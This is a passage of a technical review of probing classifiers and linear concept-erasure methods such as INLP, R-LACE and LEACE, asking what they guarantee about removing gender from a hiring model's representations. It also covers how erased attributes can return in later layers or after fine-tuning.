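Much of the research on probes concerns the opposite error, which is to attribute a probe's success to the representation when it is due to the power of the probe. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they built a control task in which each word in the vocabulary was given a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and they trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus the accuracy on the control task.

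A linear probe on ELMo was 97.2% accurate on parts of speech and 71.2% accurate on random tags, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its high score on parts of speech is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar, because it learned the random tags almost as well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the way to deal with this problem.

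Selectivity is a poor guide to choosing a probe for a certificate, because it favours weak probes. That preference suits research on how a model represents grammar, where the aim is to learn what the model has computed and a probe that computes much of the answer itself obscures this. But a certificate that gender is unreadable has to account for anyone who might try to read it. If a powerful probe can predict gender from the representation, the representation carries information about gender, however much computation the probe needed to extract it.

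*Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions what a control task measures. Its own probe was 74.5% accurate on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe compared, although a different test had suggested the reverse. One possible explanation in the paper is that representations encode which word they stand for, so a good score on random tags may partly reflect the representation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. This measures both how well a probe finally performs and how much effort it needs to get there.

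Control tasks are useful when a probe finds nothing. If a probe learns thousands of arbitrary tags from some representations but cannot learn gender from them, we at least know that it can be trained on them. Control tasks can also help explain a positive result. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on a model's internal states at different points in its reasoning. Because a probe might score well just by detecting a state's position, one of the paper's controls shuffles labels only among states at the same position. The firm could likewise shuffle gender labels within each occupation. A probe that relies only on occupation, which is correlated with gender, would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

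### Are protected attributes encoded linearly?

If models always encoded protected attributes linearly, a linear probe's failure to find an attribute would be strong evidence that it was absent. *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models* (Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2026) compares linear probes with one-hidden-layer networks to test whether the encoding is linear, using eight datasets and eleven families of language model. The attributes included gender, dialect and the identity groups that hate speech mentions or targets. Linear probes did better overall, but only by a tiny margin.

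However, the networks did better than linear probes on Jigsaw (a collection of online comments), on tweets labelled by dialect, and with some models, including Llama-3.2-1B. Their advantage on Jigsaw carried over to other datasets. Jigsaw was the largest dataset, with 10 to 20 times as many training examples as two of the other hate-speech collections. Networks usually need more data than linear probes, so some of the apparent linearity may be due to small datasets. Scores also varied widely between identity groups within one dataset, so a result for gender is a poor guide to the result for ethnicity.

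A null result doesn't show that the information is absent, because the probe may have failed. Schröder and colleagues found that OpenAI's embedding models gave the best results on most datasets, but that probes on them did no better than guessing on the dialect tweets. They suggest that dialect information may not reach the last layer of these models. It is also possible that the probes failed again, since training also failed to converge for many other models on the same dataset.

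Even a firm finding that models encode gender linearly would apply only to unedited representations. If a method removes everything a linear probe can use, any gender information that remains is nonlinear, so a linear probe can't detect it.

### Tools that translate activations into text

In 2025 and 2026 researchers also developed tools that turn activations into text. In one common design, developers train a second language model to take another model's activations as part of its input and answer questions about them. The firm could give such a tool the model's representation of a CV and ask whether the applicant is a woman. It could also ask for a general description, which might reveal an attribute nobody had thought to probe for, such as pregnancy.

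A positive result from such a tool needs checking. The tool might output "woman" because the representation contains the occupation "nurse", or it might produce a plausible answer that has no basis in the representation. But if its answers predict gender on many held-out CVs better than the majority baseline, then, as with a successful ordinary probe, the representation carries information about gender.

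A description that doesn't mention gender is much weaker evidence. It may leave gender out because other things about the CV are more prominent. The tool may also have been trained only on ordinary activations, and a representation edited by an erasure method could differ from those. Without further training, the tool is a single fixed classifier, whereas a probe can be trained to detect whatever traces of gender remain. A firm that wanted to include such a tool in its evidence could retrain it on erased representations with known gender labels, then test it on planted signals as it does its other probes.

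## What does linear concept erasure guarantee?

Linear concept erasure guarantees that every group has the same average representation, so no linear predictor of the attribute can beat a constant guess under a standard loss such as cross-entropy. The guarantee is exact only for the data used to fit the eraser. It does not cover other layers, nonlinear probes or subgroups of the population.

The main methods all use projection, which removes a representation's component along some direction. If w is a unit vector in that direction, projection replaces the representation h with h − (w·h)w. A probe that scores people by w·h then gives everyone zero.

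To see how the methods differ, suppose the firm's model represents each CV as two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and there are as many women as men. Women average (1, 0) and men (−1, 0). Within each gender, both numbers have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.5.

### From many projections to one

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The developer trains a linear probe to predict the attribute, then removes the component of each representation that lies along the probe's weights, so that probe can no longer predict the attribute. The developer then trains a new probe on the projected representations, removes its direction too, and repeats this until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common class. For a binary attribute, each round removes one dimension.

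The team tested INLP on word vectors, using words with strong male or female associations. A linear classifier separated the two sets perfectly at first, but its accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds of INLP. Removing ten learned directions lowered it to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked ones, such as the difference between "he" and "she", left it at 80.7%.

INLP needs many rounds because the best direction for predicting an attribute is usually not the direction in which the group averages differ. In the example, the averages differ only in x₁, but the best linear probe scores people by x₁ − 0.5x₂, because subtracting some of x₂ cancels variation that the two numbers share. If both groups are normally distributed, this probe is right 88% of the time. Removing the probe's direction leaves one number per person, proportional to x₁ + 2x₂. The group averages still differ on this number,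 so a second probe is right 65% of the time. Removing the second probe's direction erases gender, but it also erases everything else in the representation.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, turned the problem into a game between a linear predictor and a projection that may remove only k directions:

min over θ, max over P, of the total loss when θ·Ph predicts z

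The predictor's weights θ are chosen to minimize the loss, and the projection P is chosen to maximize it. For linear regression, the team solved this game exactly. The optimal projection removes a single direction, the covariance between the representation and the attribute, which is (1, 0) in the example. The team found no such formula for classification, so their method, R-LACE, searches numerically. To make the search easier, it also allows weighted averages of projections. It then alternates between small improvements to θ and P.

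They compared R-LACE with INLP on Bias in Bios, using representations from BERT, an early language model, that they had first compressed to 300 numbers. The accuracy of linear classifiers was as follows:

| Erasure | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| Majority baseline | 53.5% | 30.0% |

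Removing one well-chosen direction was as effective at preventing linear classifiers from predicting gender as removing the hundred directions INLP chose. It lowered accuracy on profession by 0.3 points, compared with 7.2 for INLP.

Mean projection finds such a direction without a search. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) subtracts one group's mean from the other's and removes each vector's component along the difference, which makes the two means equal. In the example, this sets x₁ to zero and keeps x₂. On word vectors, one such projection lowered a linear classifier's accuracy on gender to 50.6%, a level INLP needed 14 rounds to reach.

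Mean projection also changed the vectors less than INLP did. For 40 random words, it changed 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours, compared with 43 for INLP. INLP raised the vectors' agreement with human judgements of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489, but Haghighatkhah and colleagues obtained about the same improvement by following mean projection with 34 projections in random directions. The improvement therefore came from having fewer dimensions and had little to do with gender. When a model is measured before and after INLP, some of the change may likewise come from the number of projections rather than from removing the concept.

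### The LEACE theorem

In *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, Nora Belrose and colleagues proved exactly when a representation h hides an attribute z from linear predictors. Three conditions are equivalent:

- For every convex loss, no linear predictor of z from h has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor.
- The mean of h is the same in every group.
- Every number in h has zero covariance with z.

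A loss is convex if averaging several predictions never gives a higher loss than the average of their losses. Cross-entropy and squared error are convex, but the proportion of wrong yes-or-no answers is not.

Equal means are enough to ensure that no linear predictor does better than the best constant predictor. Replacing each person's prediction with the average prediction for their group cannot increase the average loss, because the loss is convex. For a linear predictor, a group's average prediction is the prediction at the group's mean. If the means are equal, everyone therefore gets the same prediction after the replacement, so a constant predictor does at least as well as the original linear one.

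Conversely, if the covariance between h and z is not zero, a linear predictor can beat the best constant predictor. For a binary attribute under cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights on h, taken at the best constant predictor, is minus the covariance between h and z. A small weight in the direction of the covariance therefore lowers the loss.

Mean projection therefore already gives the full guarantee, as would any other linear map that removes the covariance direction. LEACE is the one that moves the representations least:

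r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean. W is a whitening transformation, which rescales the data so that every direction has variance 1 and no two are correlated, and W⁺ reverses it. P keeps only the part of the whitened data that lies along its covariance with the attribute. LEACE thus whitens the data, isolates the part correlated with z, reverses the whitening and subtracts the result. For a binary attribute, with s for the covariance between h and z and Σ for the covariance matrix of h (assuming it can be inverted), the formula simplifies to:

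r(h) = h − s · [sᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [sᵀΣ⁻¹s]

In the example, μ is (0, 0) and, with women coded as 1 and men as −1, s is (1, 0). The variance of x₁ is 2, of which 1 comes from variation within the groups and 1 from the gap between them. The variance of x₂ is 1 and the covariance is 0.5, so the fraction in the formula works out as x₁ − 0.5x₂. LEACE subtracts this from x₁ and leaves x₂ alone:

(x₁, x₂) → (0.5x₂, x₂)

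Since x₂ averages zero for both women and men, both group means are now (0, 0), as the theorem requires. The mean squared movement is the average of (x₁ − 0.5x₂)², which is 2 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75. Mean projection sets x₁ to zero, so its mean squared movement is the average of x₁², which is 2.

No linear eraser could move the data less than LEACE does. Each new number has to be a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ that is uncorrelated with gender, and only multiples of x₂ meet that condition. Linear regression gives 0.5x₂ as the closest multiple to the old x₁, and the closest to the old x₂ is x₂ itself. The same reasoning applies in any number of dimensions. LEACE finds the best replacement for each number separately, so it moves the data least however one weights the numbers when measuring movement.

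Both methods leave the same information, x₂. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that if two erasers remove the same directions, a linear classifier retrained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes identical predictions after either. LEACE moves the representations less, which matters when the rest of the model stays frozen, because later layers then receive inputs closer to those they were trained on. On BERT's representations of the biographies, LEACE reduced linear classifiers to the majority baseline about a hundred times faster than R-LACE, and profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

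### What the guarantee covers

The theorem concerns losses, not accuracy, and the four-cluster example showed that the two can diverge. Outliers can make them diverge further. Suppose a representation is a single number that is 0 for every man, 1 for 90% of women and −9 for the other 10%. Both groups average zero, so LEACE would change nothing. But the rule "woman if the number is above 0.5" correctly classifies every man and 90% of women, or 95% of people if the groups are equally large. Haghighatkhah and colleagues warn that outliers can defeat mean projection in this way. INLP's developers had defined guarding in terms of accuracy, so two papers can use "linear guardedness" to mean different things. A certificate should state the condition that the developer verified, which for LEACE is that the group means are equal.

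On the data used for fitting, that condition holds almost perfectly. *TEMPER* (2026), which applies LEACE to face-recognition representations, reports that the group means coincide to within 10⁻¹³, although other probes could still recover information about the attributes. A linear probe that scores at chance on the fitting data is therefore no evidence that erasure succeeded. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fully trained logistic probe has an AUC of exactly 0.5 on that data by construction.

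The guarantee is weaker on new data, because the developer estimates the group means from a sample. Suppose the developer fits LEACE on n people, using representations with d numbers each, and the attribute was easy to read before erasure. He et al. show that the squared distance between the groups' true means after erasure, measured in whitened units, is then proportional to d/n. For two groups of equal size, it is roughly 4d/n. If the firm fits LEACE on 10,000 CVs with 3,072 numbers each, the groups remain about 1.1 standard deviations apart. If the groups are normally distributed, a linear probe trained on enough new CVs could then be right about 70% of the time. If the firm had fitted LEACE on a million CVs, the probe could be right only about 52% of the time.

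A larger sample does not help if the population changes. Suppose that, in the two-number example, next year's female applicants average (1, 0.5) and the male applicants average (−1, −0.5). LEACE still maps everyone to (0.5x₂, x₂), but x₂ now differs between the groups, and a linear probe is right 69% of the time. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues say that INLP also assumes the training data come from the same distribution as the data the model will be used on, which they call hard to achieve in practice.

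The guarantee also applies only to the edited vector and to linear predictors, so it is most useful when the next step that uses the vector is linear. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore apply INLP just before a network's last linear layer and then retrain that layer. If the firm did this with LEACE, the average score for "interview" would be the same for men and women in the fitting data. The interview rates could still differ, because a threshold turns the scores into decisions, and the 95% example shows how well a threshold can separate groups with equal means.

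### Is the probe's direction the attribute's direction?

INLP assumes that a probe for gender points in the direction in which the model represents gender. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) show that this assumption can fail even in very favourable conditions. They suppose that some of the numbers in a representation depend only on the attribute, that the others depend only on the main task, and that the first group is enough to predict the attribute perfectly. A probe for the attribute may still use the second group, even though doing so would not make it more accurate.

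The reason is the margin, the distance from a classifier's boundary to the nearest example. Some training methods maximise the margin directly, and logistic regression approaches the same solution if the data is perfectly separable and training runs long enough. The lemma concerns the probe with the largest margin among those that use only the attribute's numbers. If the task's numbers also separate the examples nearest to that probe's boundary, then the probe with the largest margin overall gives the task's numbers some weight. This is because tilting the boundary slightly towards the task moves it further from the nearest examples, while the other examples are far enough away that a small tilt doesn't reduce the margin.

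The table below shows this with four people. The first number is positive for surgeons and negative for nurses, and the second is positive for women and negative for men. A probe that uses only the second number and a probe that adds the two numbers both classify all four people correctly, but the first has a margin of 1 and the second has a margin of 1.41, the largest possible. INLP would therefore project along (1, 1), while mean projection uses the difference between the group averages, which lies entirely in the second number.

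| Person | Before | After one round of INLP | After mean projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female surgeon | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Female nurse | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) | (−1, 0) |
| Male surgeon | (1, −3) | (2, −2) | (1, 0) |
| Male nurse | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) |

Before projection, a classifier that predicts "surgeon" when the first number is positive is always right and does not use gender. After INLP's first round, the female surgeon and the male nurse have identical representations. A new female surgeon at (1, 3) would move to (−1, 1), and the classifier would label her a nurse. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the same failure with a drawing of a profession classifier that becomes unfair after projection. They also prove that later rounds cannot undo this mixing, and that enough rounds can shrink the whole representation to zero.

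Their experiments dropped the simplifying assumptions. For each of four datasets, they trained a classifier only on examples with the same value of the attribute, so the attribute could not help it predict the task label. One such classifier predicted sentiment in tweets, with race as the attribute. Another detected whether one sentence contradicts another, with the presence of negation words as the attribute. They froze the classifier and applied INLP to its representations, varying how often the attribute and task labels agreed, from 50% (no correlation) upwards. Ideally, INLP would have left these classifiers' predictions unchanged.

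On the contradiction task, the classifier ended up guessing at random at every level of correlation above 50%. On two Twitter tasks, its accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. On an artificial task where the labels agreed 80% of the time, when accuracy began to drop, changing the attribute in the text shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, a larger shift than before INLP.

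A frozen classifier is a harsh test because it cannot adapt to its new inputs, but the original INLP experiments found large losses even after retraining the last layer. When 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad tweets were in African-American English, INLP reduced sentiment accuracy from 84% to 67%. Some of that drop came from losing race as a shortcut for predicting sentiment. However, the unedited classifier reached 76% when race and sentiment were uncorrelated, so INLP probably removed information about sentiment as well.

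Mean projection and LEACE avoid much of this criticism because they do not train a probe. They use group averages, which depend on every example, instead of the few examples nearest to a boundary, and they remove a single direction for a binary attribute. In the four-person example, LEACE also leaves the first number unchanged. Belrose and colleagues cite Kumar and colleagues' work as a reason to avoid INLP's repeated projections.

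### When the attribute and the task are correlated

In the four-person example, half of each gender were surgeons. But if more men than women are surgeons, the difference between the group averages partly reflects profession, and every method that makes the averages equal must also remove some information about profession.

Suppose that 80% of men and 20% of women are surgeons and the rest are nurses, and that a representation holds a profession number (1 for surgeons, −1 for nurses) and a gender number (1 for women, −1 for men). Women then average (−0.6, 1) and men (0.6, −1). A weighted sum of the two numbers is uncorrelated with gender only if it is a multiple of (profession + 0.6 × gender). That sum is 1.6 for female surgeons, 0.4 for male surgeons, −0.4 for female nurses and −1.6 for male nurses. It averages zero for both women and men, so an erasure that keeps only this sum succeeds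 by LEACE's standard.

But among surgeons, or among nurses, anyone who sees this number can tell the women from the men without error. The erasure has also made profession harder to read for most surgeon–nurse pairs. In 64% of them, the surgeon is male and the nurse is female, and the gap between the two has shrunk from 2 to 0.8.

He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. Suppose a linear score for profession gave surgeons a higher average than nurses, and women and men had the same average within each profession. Since men are more likely to be surgeons, they would have a higher average overall, which would violate linear guardedness. An erased representation that still predicts profession linearly must therefore carry linear information about gender within at least one profession.

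They tested this on chest X-rays, with collapsed lung as the task and the presence of a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment, as the attribute to hide. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The erasure looks successful if this is not checked, because probes that saw only the erased representations predicted the tube less well than the diagnosis alone did. The same kind of leakage remained in all four image models they tested on photographs of faces.

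Erasure also does more damage to other information when that information is correlated with the erased concept. Holstege and colleagues measured the odds that Llama models follow a profession with "he" rather than "she", and separated the effect of stereotypes (as with "plumber") from that of factual gender (as with "waitress"). In Llama 3 8B, a one-unit increase in a profession's factual score multiplied the odds of "he" by 19.0 before erasure. Removing the stereotype direction lowered this figure to 7.7 with LEACE and to 3.5 with SAL, a method equivalent to mean projection for binary attributes. Holstege and colleagues' own method, SPLICE, chooses its projection to preserve the covariance with a stated task, and lowered the figure only to 13.4. All three methods reduced the effect of stereotypes by a similar amount.

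The conflict that He and colleagues describe applies to SPLICE. Because SPLICE preserves the linear signal for the task, it must leave some linear information about a correlated attribute among people with the same task label. He and colleagues instead propose a version of LEACE that makes the group means equal within each task label. With this version, a linear classifier regained most of the diagnostic accuracy it had lost under ordinary LEACE, and leakage within each diagnosis was similar. But the attribute becomes linearly predictable across the whole population to the extent that the task predicts it.

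Kumar and colleagues' criticism therefore still holds in a narrower form. The direction that LEACE removes may not be the attribute's own direction. The guarantee is unaffected because it depends only on the group means, but the choice of direction affects how much other information the erasure destroys and what remains readable within subgroups. If gender and occupation are correlated among the firm's applicants, the firm can make gender linearly unreadable across all applicants or within each occupation, but not both if the representation must still predict occupation linearly. The firm would therefore have to specify in its certificate which it chose.

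## Can an erased attribute be recovered or come back?

A nonlinear classifier can often recover an attribute from a vector after linear erasure. Even when it cannot, later layers of the same model can rebuild the attribute from unedited parts of the input, and further training can teach the model the attribute again.

### Equal averages, unequal spread

Linear erasure makes the group averages equal, but groups with the same average can differ in how widely their members vary around it. Suppose that after erasure, the firm's representation of a CV is a single number, normally distributed around 0 with a variance of 1 for men and 9 for women. Its covariance with gender is zero, so LEACE has nothing left to remove. Yet a value far from 0 is more likely to come from a woman's CV. The rule "woman if the absolute value is above 1.57" classifies 60% of women and 88% of men correctly, so with equally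 large groups it is right about 74% of the time.

Gender is easier to predict from several such numbers than from one. With ten that are independent within each gender, a classifier that adds up their squares is right about 99% of the time, and a small neural network can approximate that sum. Linear erasure can delete a direction, but it applies the same linear map to everyone, so each group keeps its own spread in the remaining directions.

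### Debiased word embeddings

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed how much gender information remained in word embeddings after two early methods for removing it. The first, by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016), uses projection. The second, from 2018, trains new embeddings that concentrate gender in the last number of each vector, and users then drop that number.

Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words that leaned most strongly towards either gender before debiasing, excluding words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. They trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of these words and tested it on the other 4,000. It predicted the original leaning with 88.9% accuracy after the first debiasing method and 96.5% after the second, compared with over 98% before debiasing. A clustering algorithm given no gender labels split the 1,000 most biased words into two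 groups, which matched the original leaning for 92.5% of the words after the first method and 85.6% after the second.

The methods changed how each word related to explicitly gendered words, but most pairs of neutral words stayed as similar as before. "Nurse" was no longer closer to feminine words, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A CV classifier that learned to mark down one of these words could therefore mark down the others.

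The test used the most strongly gendered words, so the accuracies would probably be lower for an average word. The clustering result also suggests that the methods failed even at linear erasure. The algorithm assigns each word to the nearer of two centres, so the boundary between the clusters is flat. If a flat boundary separates the groups this well, their averages almost certainly still differ. The study is therefore strong evidence against removing one hand-picked direction, but weaker evidence against LEACE, which makes the averages equal.

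### What a classifier's decisions can reveal

Suppose the firm erases gender from the model's last layer and trains a linear classifier on the edited vectors. The classifier's decisions might reveal gender even if no linear probe can read it from the vectors. In the paper that defined guardedness through V-information, Ravfogel and colleagues proved that this leakage is limited when the classifier chooses between two answers but can be almost total when it chooses among more.

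For two answers, suppose the classifier invites a fraction a of the women and b of the men to interview, in a pool with as many women as men. Someone who sees only the decisions could guess "woman" for everyone invited and "man" for everyone else. That guess is right with probability

½a + ½(1 − b) = ½ + ½(a − b)

The guess is also a linear classification of the edited vectors, because it uses the interview classifier's weights and threshold. If no linear classifier beats chance by more than ε, then a − b cannot exceed 2ε. Reversing the guesses gives the same limit for b − a. So if linear probes beat chance by at most two percentage points, the interview rates differ by at most four percentage points. Ravfogel and colleagues state the bound as 4ε because they add the gap in rejections, which is equally large, to the gap in invitations.

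The bound requires equal numbers of women and men overall, but not within each occupation. It also requires a limit on the accuracy of every linear classifier, which LEACE does not guarantee because its theorem is about losses. In the example with unequal variances, women and men have the same average, but a firm that interviews everyone above 1.57 invites 30% of the women and 6% of the men. The rule "woman if above 1.57" is 62% accurate, which is 12 points above chance, so ε is 12 points and the 24-point gap is the largest the bound allows.

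Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a version for V-information, covering linear models that can output only two probabilities, one for each side of the boundary. Applying one such model to another's decisions is equivalent to applying a single model of the same kind to the vectors, so the decisions cannot leak more than the vectors do.

This argument fails when the classifier chooses among more than two answers. Take the earlier four-cluster example, in which linear probes do no better than guessing. The firm now assigns applicants to four teams with a softmax classifier, which computes a linear score for each team and picks the team with the highest score. With the weights below, the classifier puts all the women in teams 1 and 3 and all the men in teams 2 and 4.

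| CV near | Team 1 (1, 1) | Team 2 (−1, 1) | Team 3 (−1, −1) | Team 4 (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), women | **4** | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| (−2, −2), women | −4 | 0 | **4** | 0 |
| (−2, 2), men | 0 | **4** | 0 | −4 |
| (2, −2), men | 0 | −4 | 0 | **4** |

Anyone who sees the team assignments can tell each applicant's gender. The four scores are linear in the vector, so a linear probe could not use them to predict gender either. But choosing the highest score is a nonlinear step, and it makes gender recoverable. Ravfogel and colleagues prove more generally that if flat boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one gender, there is a softmax classifier whose answers reveal almost everything about gender.

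One experiment used R-LACE to erase gender from BERT's vectors for the biographies in Bias in Bios. Linear models then beat the majority baseline by no more than two points when predicting gender. The researchers also trained a chain of two linear models. The first assigned each biography one of several labels, and the second predicted gender from the label. The labels had no fixed meaning, so training could choose whichever ones revealed gender best. With two labels, the chain recovered some information about gender, but less than the original vectors contained. With four to eight labels, it recovered almost all the gender information in the original vectors.

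The team also trained classifiers to choose between two professions, using 15 random pairs, and their predictions revealed far less about gender than the chain's labels did. The results for four or more labels come only from labels optimised to reveal gender, so they show how much a downstream classifier could leak, and a real profession classifier may leak much less. They also show that a very small neural network can recover gender, since the network needs only a softmax with four to eight outputs followed by a linear model.

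### Return in later layers

Later layers can restore an attribute that a developer erases at a middle layer. Each layer first updates every token's vector with information from other tokens, a step known as attention, and then passes each vector through a small neural network. Attention can bring gender back from unedited tokens. If the firm edits only the vector for a CV's last token, the next layer can still draw on the tokens that name a women's college. The small network can turn a nonlinear trace, such as the one in the four clusters, into a linear one.

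*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) measured how much of an erased attribute comes back in BERT. The team used INLP to remove parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from one layer, ran the remaining layers on the edited output, and trained new probes on each of them. When the edit was in one of the first seven layers, the later probes lost only 6 to 13 percentage points compared with probes on the unedited model. When it was in the upper half of the network, they lost 17 to 46 points.

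The team then replaced the word with a blank, so that BERT had to infer its part of speech from the context. Early edits now had a more lasting effect, and after an edit at the second layer, later probes reached only 33% to 42% accuracy. This is probably because the vector for a visible word still identifies the word after the edit, so later layers can recover its part of speech. Similarly, a model could lose the linear signal for gender but still encode the word "waitress". Information could also have returned through BERT's special tokens, such as the one that summarises the whole text, because the team did not edit them.

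The clearest recent case comes from *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026), which examined AION-1, a model that represents each galaxy as 585 tokens and processes them in twelve blocks. The study used LEACE to erase a galaxy's spatial extent from the output of the first block, and measured how well linear probes could predict it. The measure was R², the share of the variation in spatial extent that a probe explains.

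| Where the probe reads | Unedited | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Output of block 1, where the eraser acts | 0.903 | 0.000 |
| After the attention step of block 2 | 0.912 | 0.909 |
| End of the encoder | 0.936 | 0.913 |

Zhang and colleagues fitted the eraser to the average of a galaxy's token vectors and then applied it to each token. The erasure met the theorem's guarantee, but that guarantee covered only the average. One attention step restored nearly all of the information that linear probes could read.

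Attention could expose an attribute that an eraser fitted to the average of the tokens misses. Suppose one token of a CV holds +1 for women and −1 for men, and another token holds the reverse. Their average is 0 for everyone, so the eraser removes nothing. If the next layer's attention gives the first token a weight of three quarters and the second a weight of one quarter, the result is +0.5 for women and −0.5 for men. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether this happens in AION-1.

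The information that returned did not fully replace what the erasure removed. Probes at the end of the encoder predicted redshift, which indicates a galaxy's distance, with an R² of 0.918 in the unedited model and 0.865 after the erasure. An eraser fitted to shuffled labels lowered R² only to 0.908. An erasure can therefore damage a model's predictions without keeping the attribute out of later layers.

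### Erasing at every layer

*LEACE* proposes concept scrubbing, which erases the attribute at every layer. The developer fits an eraser to the vectors entering the first layer, applies it, and runs the layer on the edited vectors. The developer then fits a new eraser to that layer's output and repeats the process through the last layer. The erasers have to be fitted in this order because an edit at one layer changes the inputs to all later ones, so erasers fitted separately to the unedited model would no longer make the averages equal. INLP removes so many dimensions that applying it at every layer would reduce a language model's output to gibberish.

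Belrose and colleagues tested scrubbing by removing part-of-speech information from seven language models. They fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million tokens, then measured how well each model predicted another 4.2 million. The results for four of the models appear below in bits per byte, where lower is better. SAL is the method similar to mean projection, and the last column is a baseline that uses only token frequencies.

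| Model | Unedited | Random directions erased | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Erasing random directions did almost no harm to the larger models, but scrubbing parts of speech made Pythia 12B worse than the token-frequency baseline. Predicting the next word depends heavily on grammar, so scrubbing gender might do much less harm. The experiments do not show whether it would, because Belrose and colleagues erased gender only from BERT's last layer. They say that scrubbing still needs to be tested on narrower concepts.

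Scrubbing gender would also be harder in one respect, because an applicant's gender is a property of the whole CV, while each token has its own part of speech. If the firm labelled every token with the applicant's gender and fitted one eraser per layer to all of them, it would equalise only the averages over all positions. The two-token example would meet this condition at the layer where it occurs. The next eraser could remove the linear signal that attention then creates, but the small network in the same layer might already have used it. A nonlinear trace could escape in the same way. The firm would also need an eraser after the last layer, or the decision would use that layer's output unedited.

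### Return after further training

Companies often fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), and the effect on an erased attribute depends on which layers change. If a company retrains only the layers after the eraser, the edited vectors and their guarantee stay the same, but the model's decisions can still change. When Belrose and colleagues refitted their profession classifier on the edited biographies, its accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.1%, but the typical gap between women and men in how often it recognised their profession also rose, from 0.084 to 0.158. The gap had been 0.198 before the erasure, so retraining one linear layer undid about two thirds of the improvement.

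If the firm retrains the layers before the eraser, the guarantee no longer holds. The eraser removes a direction it learned from the old vectors, and the new vectors may encode gender in a different one. The guarantee fails in the same way when the applicant population changes.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested whether reducing bias before fine-tuning reduces it afterwards. They used projection to remove a bias subspace from the representations of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, then fine-tuned the model to predict occupations from biographies without pronouns. Before fine-tuning, the projection reduced the model's tendency to associate occupations with "he" or "she". After fine-tuning, the classifier was still about 1.3 times as likely to identify surgeons correctly when they were men as when they were women, whatever the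 strength of the projection.

Similar disparities appeared when the team fine-tuned a network with random starting weights. That network had no stereotypes from pretraining, so the fine-tuning data were enough to create them. In a regression across the experiments, a 10% rise in the share of women in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the rate at which the classifier recognised women in that occupation relative to men. A large reduction in bias before fine-tuning was associated with a change of only 0.5%. Balancing the number of women and men in each occupation did not reduce the pretrained model's disparities either, perhaps because the biographies still described women and men differently.

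In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, however, Jin and colleagues (2020) found that some of the benefit of bias mitigation carried over to a new task. They fine-tuned models with an explicit penalty for bias, then fine-tuned them again on the new task without the penalty. Steed and colleagues consider this compatible with their own result, since in both cases fine-tuning partly overwrote what the model had learned before. In *RobustDebias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) report that ordinary fine-tuning often amplifies the social biases in its training data. They therefore mitigate bias during fine-tuning, with a method that optimises for unfavourable mixes of data instead of the average.

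These studies mainly concern biased behaviour rather than whether a probe can read a protected attribute, but they show that a firm cannot assume a property measured before fine-tuning will hold afterwards.

### Lessons from unlearning

*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) describes the aim of unlearning as a lasting change to a model's weights, after which the model no longer reliably generates knowledge about a concept such as Harry Potter. Erased knowledge often returns quickly. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) studied an image generator from which an erasure method had removed ten kinds of object. An image classifier recognised the requested object in 74.9% of pictures before the erasure and 0.5% after. About 200 steps of fine-tuning that reversed the erasure objective raised the figure to 76.7%.

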